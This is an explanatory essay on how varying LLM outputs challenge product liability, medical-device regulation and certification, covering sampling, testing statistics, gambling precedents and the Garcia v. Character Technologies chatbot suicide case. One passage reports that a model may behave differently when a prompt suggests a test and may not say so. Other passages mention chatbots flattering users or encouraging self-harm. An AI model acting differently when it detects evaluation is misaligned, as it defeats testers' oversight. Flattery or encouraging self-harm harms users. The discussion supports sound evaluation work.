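# How product, consumer, medical-device and certification law handles AI systems whose outputs vary

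## Why the same input gives different outputs, and where the law expects sameness

Product liability, consumer protection, medical-device regulation and safety certification all rely on examining part of something to judge the whole. An engineer inspects one ladder from a production line, a laboratory tests one version of a program, or an expert witness reconstructs an accident, and the finding is then applied to every ladder, copy or run. This usually works for conventional software, because most programs compute the same result from the same data every time. It works less well for generative AI systems, which produce text, images or code on request, because many of them are nondeterministic, meaning that they can return different outputs for the same input.

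Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, argued that legal scholars had largely overlooked non-determinism. Scholars studied single decisions and overall error rates, and the slogan "code is law" rested on the assumption that code follows if/then rules. Cooper et al. wanted lawyers to consider the whole spread of outcomes a system could produce. However, they located the randomness in training and treated a finished model as deterministic. That description no longer fits language models as companies run them, because variation also enters each time someone uses the model.

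### Sampling and temperature

A language model produces text one word-piece at a time. At each step it scores every piece in its vocabulary, using the user's request and the text so far. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, a component called the sampler picks one piece, and the process repeats with that piece added to the text.

The temperature setting controls how much chance enters the pick. The software divides every score by the temperature, T, before converting the scores to probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

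Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how many days' notice a landlord must give, and the chatbot is choosing among only three possible words. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, which gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each of these by their total, 0.46, gives the new probabilities.

| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
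|---|---|---|---|
| thirty | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1 |
| sixty | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| ninety | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |

Two tenants who send the same question get the same number 46% of the time at temperature 1 and 65% of the time at temperature 0.5. Temperature 0 would require dividing by zero, so the sampler takes the highest-scoring word instead, and every tenant gets "thirty".

This kind of randomness is deliberate, and an operator can make it repeatable. Computers generate random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes setting a seed for each request in SGLang, a program for serving language models, so that runs above temperature 0 can repeat too.

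Temperature 0 is also less widely available than it used to be. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with language models on a graduate economics exam, covers reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's interface rejects the temperature setting for such models, and DeepSeek's accepts it but ignores it.

### Rounding and batches

A fixed seed or a temperature of 0 guarantees the same text only if the model's scores for possible next words are also the same, and on a busy server they often differ. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a total. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to a one followed by twenty zeros, then subtracts that large number, gets 0 because the first addition rounds away the 0.1. If it cancels the two large numbers before adding 0.1, it gets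 0.1.

Servers group requests from many users into a batch, and the graphics processor's software splits up the sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size, which changes the order of addition. Batch size varies with traffic, so a user's scores can shift in their last digits depending on how many other people are sending requests. This usually doesn't affect the text, but when two candidate words are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen, and every later step then builds on a different text.

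In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) observed this in a small open model. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again under load. The two outputs for each request often matched for hundreds of word-pieces, but almost nothing matched after the first difference.

The best-known demonstration is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. Its researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0. They got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 word-pieces. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The researchers then replaced the routines whose order of addition depended on batch size, and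 all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix slows the system down. In a separate test on a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one, a slowdown of about 62% from the standard software. Later the same month, LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for its own version.

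Engineers have since tried several ways to reduce the slowdown from making outputs deterministic, which varies greatly with the setup. Gond and colleagues found that when one request in a batch of eleven needed determinism, the whole batch's output per second fell by 56%. They proposed generating text the fast way, rechecking it in a fixed order and redoing only the parts that differ. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured losses of up to 74% from the standard fix and recovered much of that by padding every batch to the same size.

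These guarantees have limits. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) defined deterministic inference as producing bit-for-bit identical scores whenever the model, configuration, prompt and sampler's starting state are the same. They tested the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs. Most modes passed every comparison on one small model, but on another, all of them failed some comparisons in every category. Their own engine passed all 5,488 comparisons but ran slower than the ordinary modes. Such guarantees also do not cover changes of hardware or software, as Zhao and colleagues state of their own system.

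### Hidden context and silent updates

The model receives more than what a user types. The company running a chatbot usually adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users do not see, and often adds earlier conversation or retrieved documents. The model may therefore receive different inputs when two people type the same sentence.

The hidden part can change from one day to the next. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of its coding assistant, Claude Code, to make answers shorter. Together with other prompt changes, the instruction hurt the quality of the code, and the company withdrew it four days later. It was one of three overlapping changes behind six weeks of complaints, and Anthropic's tests did not at first reproduce the problems. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stayed the same throughout, according to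 InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic also tells developers that a model name guarantees fixed weights, but that the request routing, safety filters and sampling logic around them can change.

Providers sometimes change what runs under a model's name without announcing it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). The evidence is statistical. The two providers whose replies they report would not share details, though one said it makes changes regularly. Such changes are a separate regulatory problem, most visibly for medical devices.

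A customer sees the combined effect of all these sources of variation and cannot tell them apart. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* (Rover, Siqueira and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,104 experiments run at temperature 0 with fixed seeds. Hosted models reproduced their own output 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models run on local machines.

In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) tested how such variation affects a regulatory task in which a model decides whether public documents about a blood glucose meter meet a stated requirement. Suzuki sent 70 requests to fourteen commercial deployments, five times a day on two days. No deployment repeated every answer exactly, and twelve changed at least one verdict. Asked whether a study had used at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level, Claude Opus 5.5 returned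 "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. Eight deployments rejected temperature 0 and four ignored it, so much of this variation may be ordinary sampling.

Suzuki also ran an open model on a single machine. Without the batch fix, the output varied on 58 of the 70 requests and the verdict varied on 5. The fix made every output identical, even under simultaneous requests, and added 18% to the running time. Moving the full document-checking system to a different graphics processor changed 34 of 776 verdicts. Suzuki's employer sells that system, and nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the results.

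### Repeatable, predictable, correct, explainable

Legal writers often treat repeatability as a sign of general quality. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, says, "Identical questions should, after all, yield identical answers." But four properties are easily confused here. A system is repeatable if the same input gives the same output. It is predictable if someone who knows it can say roughly how it will behave, even on inputs nobody has tried. It is correct if its output is true or meets the stated requirement, and explainable if someone can give reasons for the output that another person can examine.

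A repeatable system can be wrong every time. If the law in the tenant's city requires sixty days' notice, the chatbot at temperature 0 gives every tenant who asks the wrong number, while at temperature 1 it gives three in ten the right one. The models tested in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) invented legal facts at temperature 0, and *LLM4Trust* (2026) found that lower temperatures made answers more consistent but had no clear relation to accuracy.

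Repeatability also doesn't make a system predictable. Suppose the tenant writes "owner" instead of "landlord", and the probability of "thirty" falls from 0.60 to 0.43 while that of "sixty" rises from 0.30 to 0.47. At temperature 1 the mix of answers shifts moderately, but at temperature 0 everyone who uses the new wording gets "sixty" instead of "thirty", and testing the original wording would not reveal this. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the effect of altered prompts on an older small model, gpt-4o-mini, at temperature 0. The share of distinct outputs was 0.24 when the prompt stayed the same and 0.57 when the researchers varied it.

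A process can be predictable overall without being repeatable. A casino cannot repeat a spin of the wheel, but it can forecast a year's takings. Similarly, a company may know its chatbot's failure rate, the share of outputs that break a stated requirement, without knowing which conversation will go wrong. Such forecasts work only if the variation follows the laws of probability. Cooper and colleagues reserve the word "stochastic" for this kind of variation and warn that some effects of hardware and software fall outside it. An unannounced update is a clear example, since last month's failure rate may be a poor guide to this month's.

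Reproducing an output also doesn't explain it. An engineer can rerun a deterministic model and get exactly the same bits, but could still show a court only a record of billions of arithmetic operations.

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked leading models of the time 500 hard questions from real cases about which party should win. Even at temperature 0, the models sometimes named different parties when asked the same question again. This failure of repeatability matters to a client who asks only once, but it does not show how often the models were right. A model that always named the same party might have been right less often. Courts also disagree on hard questions, yet the law as a whole stays largely predictable, as *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out, partly because litigants can appeal.

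### The case that open-ended input matters more

Some engineers think the attention to randomness is misplaced, because a deterministic chatbot is almost as hard to test as a random one. Testers can systematically cover the inputs to a tax program, which accepts numbers in labelled boxes, but a chatbot accepts anything a person can type. A twenty-word question in which each word has one acceptable substitute has about a million (2^20) wordings, even without spelling mistakes or an earlier conversation. Determinism would guarantee users the tested answer only if they typed a wording someone had tested, and they rarely will.

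In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) take a related position on regulated software development. They call the question of whether two runs are identical the "wrong starting point" and ask instead which differences affect the next step, since two programs with different code may do the same job equally well. They propose letting the model's output vary and then checking it, for example through a set of tests or a human approval, against conditions that people set beforehand.

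The measurements do not settle whether randomness in generation or changes to the prompt cause more variation. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, raising the temperature to 0.7 produced more variation than altering the prompt did, but the study compared the wording of outputs, not their meaning. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) used a better design that tested the two effects separately. Each model received 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu 30 times in identical form, then 75 reworded versions 30 times each.

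The argument from open-ended input seems right for testing before sale, because the untested wordings are a bigger gap than the variation within a tested one. The argument is weaker once something has gone wrong, because an investigator then has one known input and wants to know what the system did with it, which randomness makes hard to determine. Randomness also obscures the effect of changes. Suzuki notes that when outputs vary anyway, a single difference after an update could come from the update or from chance, and only repeated runs can distinguish the two.

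### Where each legal regime relies on sameness

Courts can more easily decide whether software counts as a product when every buyer receives the same thing. In product liability, courts assume sameness when they compare the unit that caused harm with its maker's design, or treat a danger in the design as one that every unit shares. At trial, an expert assumes it when rerunning a system and offering the result as proof of what happened the first time. In contract and consumer law, a court or agency assumes it when checking a seller's claim against a test of the product and applying the result to every customer's experience.

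Medical-device law relies on sameness when one version of a device is reviewed before sale. A 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), cited by Suzuki, defined a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time for the same input. European drug regulators went further in a 2025 consultation draft on AI in medicines manufacturing, which covered only "models with a deterministic output", though the drafting group has since discussed admitting generative models. Certifiers of aircraft and vehicle software rely on sameness when they accept tests of one version as evidence for every later journey. The EU AI Act relies on it in conformity assessment, in which a provider shows before sale that a system meets the legal requirements, and the result is then applied to the system's behaviour in use.

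## What repeated testing can show about a failure rate

One run is usually enough to show whether conventional software handles a given input correctly, but a nondeterministic system can pass one run and fail the next on the same input. A chatbot that gives tenants the wrong notice period half the time, for example, will pass a single test half the time. Testers therefore have to run such a system repeatedly, count the failures and estimate a failure rate, with a margin of error.

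A measured failure rate depends on the test as well as the system. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a different scoring rule or way of prompting changes the measured rate of harmful outputs even when the model is unchanged. A claim of "99% accurate" means little until the seller says what counted as an error, which inputs were used and how many runs the test included.

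### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a system passes all of n independent runs. If it fails with probability p on each run, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally look for the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. A system with a failure rate at or above this limit would produce a clean result at most 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit.

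After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The company Pieces Technologies advertised a rate of fewer than 1 in 100,000 for severe errors in its medical summaries. To support that claim, a tester needs about 300,000 outputs without a severe error. If one of n outputs fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 474,000 outputs to support the same claim.

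Kaur calculated how many outputs without a failure are needed to support different claims about a system's failure rate. Kaur also calculated how often a system with each failure rate would get through 520 prompts without a failure. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean outputs needed | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
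| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

An AdvBench test that finds no failures is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. Kaur concludes that critics are wrong to dismiss safety benchmarks altogether, but that the field should require other kinds of evidence, rather than larger benchmarks, for very rare and catastrophic failures.

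A test that finds no failures also gives no useful lower limit on the failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the standard confidence interval then starts at zero, so the result fits both a perfect system and one whose failures are too rare to have shown up. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of an unsafe output that occurs once in a million generations, which a tester who takes ten outputs per prompt will probably never see.

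Even if 300,000 outputs can be generated cheaply, one person judging them at a minute each would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Aviation's target for flight controls would be much harder to demonstrate by testing. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives that target as one failure in a billion working hours.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

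AI developers often score a model by whether it solves a problem at least once in k tries, a measure called pass@k. This measure can make an unreliable system look nearly perfect. A model that succeeds on 95% of tries is almost certain to succeed at least once in 20 tries, but its chance of succeeding on all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To have a 95% chance of 20 successes, it would need to succeed on 99.74% of tries.

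A safety rule usually requires success in all k tries. If 20 tenants ask about their notice period, 19 correct answers don't help the one who loses a home because of a wrong answer. Success in at least one try matters when the success itself is harmful. For example, someone who wants instructions for a weapon can keep asking and needs only one usable answer. In both cases, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one harmful output over the number of tries that real use will involve.

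Official guidance leaves the choice of statistic to the tester. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. It draws on the work of ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents working with missing evidence, reports a worst-case figure, the share of its 300 tasks on which an agent acted unsafely at least once, and an average figure, the average share of unsafe runs. The worst-case figure can rise but not fall as testers add runs, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the number of runs.

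Averages also don't show where failures occur. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft voluntary guidance for benchmark tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argued that testers should run every task several times and report consistency as well as accuracy. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models five times on each task and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

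Repeated testing can distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails different tasks on each run. Suppose two chatbots both have a failure rate of 5%. The first always fails on the same one question in twenty, while the second has a 5% chance of failing each time it is asked any question. If a user picks a question at random and asks it 20 times, the first chatbot answers correctly every time in 95% of cases, and the second in only 36%. The developer of the first can find and block the questions it fails, but this doesn't work for the second because it can fail on any question.

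### Many runs of a few prompts

The margin of error therefore has two sources: some prompts cause more failures than others, and the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. If a tester draws m prompts at random and runs each one r times, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

B/m + W/(m × r)

where B is the variance in failure rates between prompts and W is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. Extra runs reduce only the second term.

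Suppose a chatbot fails half the time on one prompt in ten and never fails on the others. Its overall failure rate is 5%, B is 0.0225 and W is 0.025. The table shows the standard error, which is roughly how far a typical estimate falls from the true 5%.

| Prompts | Runs of each | Total outputs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 4.7 |
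| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.7 |

Increasing the number of runs a hundredfold barely helps if the ten prompts stay the same. Worse, there is a 35% chance that all ten are prompts on which the chatbot never fails. The tester would then see 1,000 clean outputs and, if they wrongly treated them as independent, would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.3%.

Kaur describes a standard correction for this, which divides the number of outputs by 1 + (r − 1)ρ, where r is the number of outputs per prompt and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between prompts. Here ρ is 0.47, so 1,000 outputs from ten prompts provide about as much information as 21 independent outputs. The same problem arises when testers write many prompts from one template, because the answers tend to succeed or fail together.

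Published results often omit the data needed to make the correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which gave a harmful answer to 4 of 328 prompts. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce harm. Anthropic generated five answers to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers cannot calculate how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

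*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. Running the test enough times can measure benchmark accuracy very precisely, but the estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which questions the test happened to include. A seller who calls a chatbot 98% accurate is normally claiming 98% generalized accuracy, because customers will ask their own questions.

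The report's statistical model can also estimate how much of the variance comes from each source. In NIST's example, a group of language models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic questions. The models were more consistent when repeating a table problem than when repeating a logic question, but their scores varied more from one table problem to another. The method relies on more assumptions than simple averaging, though testers can check some of them.

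### Comparing two versions

Suppose a company wants to know whether an update has raised its chatbot's error rate from 2% to 3%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of outputs it needs from each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)²

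which comes to about 3,800. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The second bracket adds the variance of a single output from each version, and the last term is the square of the difference the company wants to detect. For a rise from 0.02% to 0.03%, the same formula gives about 390,000 outputs per version.

With only 500 outputs per version, the company would miss the rise from 2% to 3% more than 80% of the time. It could then truthfully report "no significant difference", but that would be weak evidence that the new version is no worse. If each version made 10 errors in 500 outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still include an increase of about 1.7 percentage points in the new version's error rate.

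Many safety benchmarks are too small for such comparisons. Kaur found that detecting a fall in harmful outputs from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per model, and that eight widely used test suites had a 15% to 59% chance of detecting it. Companies can use fewer prompts if they give both versions the same ones, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. Companies that update often will also get false alarms, because testing each update at the 5% significance level flags about one harmless update in twenty.

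### What the figures leave out

All these calculations hold only if the test inputs resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. If they don't, a test with no failures places no limit on the failure rate in use, however many outputs the tester collects. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Those queries represent ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the benchmarks represent attacks.

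The International Network also warns that a model may act differently when the prompt suggests a test, and that it may do so without mentioning the test in its output. It tells testers to keep the questions used for the final score separate from those used to adjust the prompts and settings. A developer who fixes each failure and reruns the same prompts until all of them pass has shown only that the system passes those prompts.

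A user who wants the system to fail can search for inputs that cause failure, so the average failure rate over random inputs is a poor measure of the risk from such a person. Levy and Perl's certification proposal, which is based on a statistical tool called RoMA, excludes deliberate attacks for a similar reason, since it treats failures as random events. Companies instead hire experts to attack the system, but an expert who tries a hundred prompts and learns from each has, in Kaur's terms, run one trial, not a hundred. The strength of the evidence from a failed attack depends on how well the method distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones. If the method breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a failed attack multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. If it breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, a failed attack multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

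Failures can also occur together. A wrong document in a chatbot's database or a faulty update can mislead thousands of users on the same day. A tester who collects 300,000 outputs in one afternoon has tested the system in only one state, and the calculated failure rate applies only if the system stays in that state.

Finally, at this scale another AI model often decides which outputs are failures. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of good outputs, the measured failure rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times too high. If the grader flags no good outputs but catches only half of the failures, finding no failures in 300,000 outputs supports an upper limit of 1 in 50,000, not the 1 in 100,000 that a perfect grader would support. An AI grader may also share the tested model's mistakes, in which case testing more outputs will not reveal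 them.

The International Network recommends checking AI graders against human judgements on a representative sample, and possibly using several graders. Such a check is sensible but hard for rare failures, since a random sample of a few hundred outputs may contain none. The answer key can also be wrong, as the Princeton researchers found in a customer-service benchmark where grading errors made agents look overconfident when they were right.

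### Gambling machines as a precedent

Gambling regulators have long approved machines whose individual results nobody can predict. *Gaming Regulation and Mathematics* (2002) explains that regulators need statistical proof of randomness because public confidence in the industry depends on fair games. The US federal technical standard for Class II gaming, which covers bingo and similar games on tribal land, requires random number generators to be statistically random, unpredictable and non-repeatable, according to the text reproduced by FindLaw. Non-repeatability means that an operator may not start a generator in a way that reproduces an earlier sequence, whereas engineers working on deterministic language models try to make outputs repeatable.

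The generator's numbers must pass statistical tests "to a 99% confidence level". The standard lists ten possible tests, including a chi-square test of how often each number appears, a runs test for recurring patterns and a serial correlation test of whether one game affects the next. The Indiana Administrative Code also sets a 99% level for its chi-square test, and the Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario (AGCO) uses 99% intervals in *Random Number Generator (RNG)*.

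In a chi-square test, the laboratory takes the difference between the actual and expected count for each outcome, squares it, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results. Suppose it rolls a virtual die 6,000 times, expecting 1,000 of each number, and gets 1,100 sixes and 980 of each other number. The total is 12. A fair die would produce a total above 15.1 only 1% of the time, so this die passes. If the same proportions continued over 60,000 rolls, the total would be 120 and the die would fail.

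In the gambling test, a 99% confidence level is more lenient than 95%, because the laboratory rejects a generator only on results that a fair one would rarely produce. A small sample also favours the manufacturer in this test, since it may not reveal a bias, but it disadvantages the manufacturer in the zero-failure calculation, where it leaves a high limit on the failure rate. A regulator that used the gambling test for AI systems would need to set a minimum sample size, or companies could pass by testing very little.

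Gambling laboratories examine source code as well as sampling outputs. Gaming Laboratories International (GLI) is a testing company whose standards many jurisdictions use as a starting point for their own. Its draft standard for online games (GLI, 2026) would normally require that the laboratory receive the source code and that the compiled code be identical to the submitted version. Access to the code matters for the federal limit of 1 in 50 million on bias in scaling, the step that converts raw random numbers to the range a game needs. An engineer can calculate such a small bias from the code, but would need trillions of draws to find it by sampling.

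Gaming regulation shows that regulators can approve a distribution of outcomes without approving each outcome in advance, and can require sellers to disclose the odds. In its *Minimum Technical Standards for Class II Gaming Systems and Equipment* (2012), the National Indian Gaming Commission dropped the idea of minimum odds for top prizes and instead required operators to tell players when the odds exceed 100 million to one.

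The comparison with gaming devices fails in several ways. A fair die has a known correct distribution and a short list of outcomes that a computer can count, whereas a chatbot's answers have neither. AGCO's *Gaming Device Control Programs* prohibits the size of the bet or the style of play from affecting the odds, but a chatbot is useful only because its output depends on what the user types, so each prompt has its own distribution and failure rate. A laboratory could certify the random numbers that a chatbot's sampler uses, but harmful answers come mainly from the probabilities that the model gives the sampler.

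The federal standard also forbids software from arbitrarily discarding random results or altering a game's outcome after the draw. In a chatbot, however, a filter that rejects a bad answer and generates another is a safety feature, so a regulator would have to test the chatbot with its filters running.

In practice, the two industries differ most in how they handle changes. GLI's *Composite Submission Requirements* (2018) call for new certification when a generator's code changes or when it moves to a different microprocessor. Providers of language models can change either without telling customers, and Suzuki's results show that changing the hardware alone can alter a system's verdicts.

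## Whether a chatbot is a product, a service or speech

Strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful, but it applies only to products. Someone harmed by a service must usually prove negligence, meaning the provider failed to take reasonable care. A company whose chatbot gave one dangerous answer in 300,000 could defend a negligence claim by showing how thoroughly it had tested the chatbot. Under strict liability its care would be no defence, although the injured person would still have to show that the chatbot was defective.

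In the US, a company can also argue that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's words as speech. An analysis from AEI, a think tank, concludes that this defense would probably defeat most claims, including negligence claims, unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

### Why ideas and software stayed outside strict liability

US courts developed strict liability for physical goods. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law that many state courts follow, gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but never defines the word. Its successor defines a product as tangible personal property and also counts things such as electricity as products if sellers distribute them in a similar way.

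Courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, partly because strict liability could deter authors from sharing ideas. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass, and suggested that software might be a product if it failed to produce the result for which it was designed. A chatbot resembles both the book and the software, because it is software whose malfunctions often consist of bad advice.

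Courts have disagreed about whether apps are products. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver blamed the Lyft app for distracting the driver. A Florida trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned that distraction and not any idea in the app. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California court found Facebook "more akin to a service".

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

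The leading US decision on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities and other roles. Sewell Setzer III started using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and talked mainly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to the complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after an exchange with one of the characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had supplied computing services and, she alleged, the underlying technology.

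The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before it heard any evidence. They argued that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' words, and that the app was a service. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed.

Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how the two were alike. Conway drew on a 2024 opinion about platforms that remove posts, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners leave it to a language model to classify posts as hateful.

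On the product question, Conway separated Garcia's complaints about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, from those about the app itself. The complaints about the app were that it did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering. Conway wrote that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". She concluded that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from "defects in the Character A.I. app rather than ideas or expressions" within it.

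Commentators disagree about how much the ruling decided. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* calls it "a complete game-changer" that treated the company's language model as a product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* more cautiously describes "another indication of a possible shift". The cautious reading is closer to the order. Conway called the app a product, and only for some claims. She had to take Garcia's allegations as true, and she did not decide whether the app was defective.

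Conway also held that Garcia had adequately alleged that Google was liable as the maker of a component, the model itself. On this theory, building the model into the app made the app defective, because the model's humanlike manner led Sewell to read too much into its words. A foundation model could therefore come under product liability as a component of another product, even if a court never decided whether the model itself was a product.

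Conway refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025, and no higher court reviewed the ruling. The free-speech group FIRE's case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, calls the First Amendment analysis "cursory" and notes that courts have dismissed similar claims against other media for decades. Character.AI later settled, as Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

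### When the words are new for each user

Conway's line between design and content works well for a missing age check, which is the same for every user and exists before the conversation starts. It works less well for the conversation itself, because each reply depends on the model's training, standing instructions, temperature and filters, all of which the company chose. If a plaintiff only has to show that design made the harmful words possible, almost any complaint about content can become a complaint about design.

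Suppose a tenant loses a home because a chatbot gave the notice period as thirty days when the law required sixty. The tenant could say that the information was wrong, which makes the case look like the mushroom encyclopedia. The tenant could also blame the same error on the company for setting the temperature too high or failing to check answers against the statute, which makes the chatbot look like a faulty instrument.

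Plaintiffs may also struggle to link a chatbot's sentence to a particular design choice. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a generative model chooses one word over another. But this gap in knowledge also weakens the reason for exempting ideas, because the court in the mushroom case wanted to protect authors and no author composed the chatbot's sentence.

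Courts could keep the line by asking whether a claim concerns a pattern across many conversations. Suppose a plaintiff alleges that a chatbot encourages self-harm in 2% of conversations with distressed users, and that an available filter would cut this to 0.1%. That failure rate is a measurable property of the system that every user receives. A complaint that one sentence was false or offensive, by contrast, concerns content. The First Amendment problem would remain, because the filter would also block some words that users want to read. The plaintiff would also still have to prove that the missing filter caused their own injury.

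### Winning without the product label

A plaintiff can win a large award even if the court rules that there is no product. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), the judge ruled that social media platforms were not products under product liability law but allowed negligence claims to continue. *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a test case from that group, reached a jury in 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said that using Instagram and YouTube as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health.

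On March 25, 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages and held Meta responsible for 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Good Morning America reported that the jurors split ten to two on every question about negligence and failure to warn.

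The judge left the verdict in place in June. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* quotes the finding that Instagram's design features harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform". An endless feed, for example, can keep a child awake whatever it shows. A court would find it harder to separate the feature from the content when a chatbot flatters its users, because the flattery consists of the words the chatbot produces.

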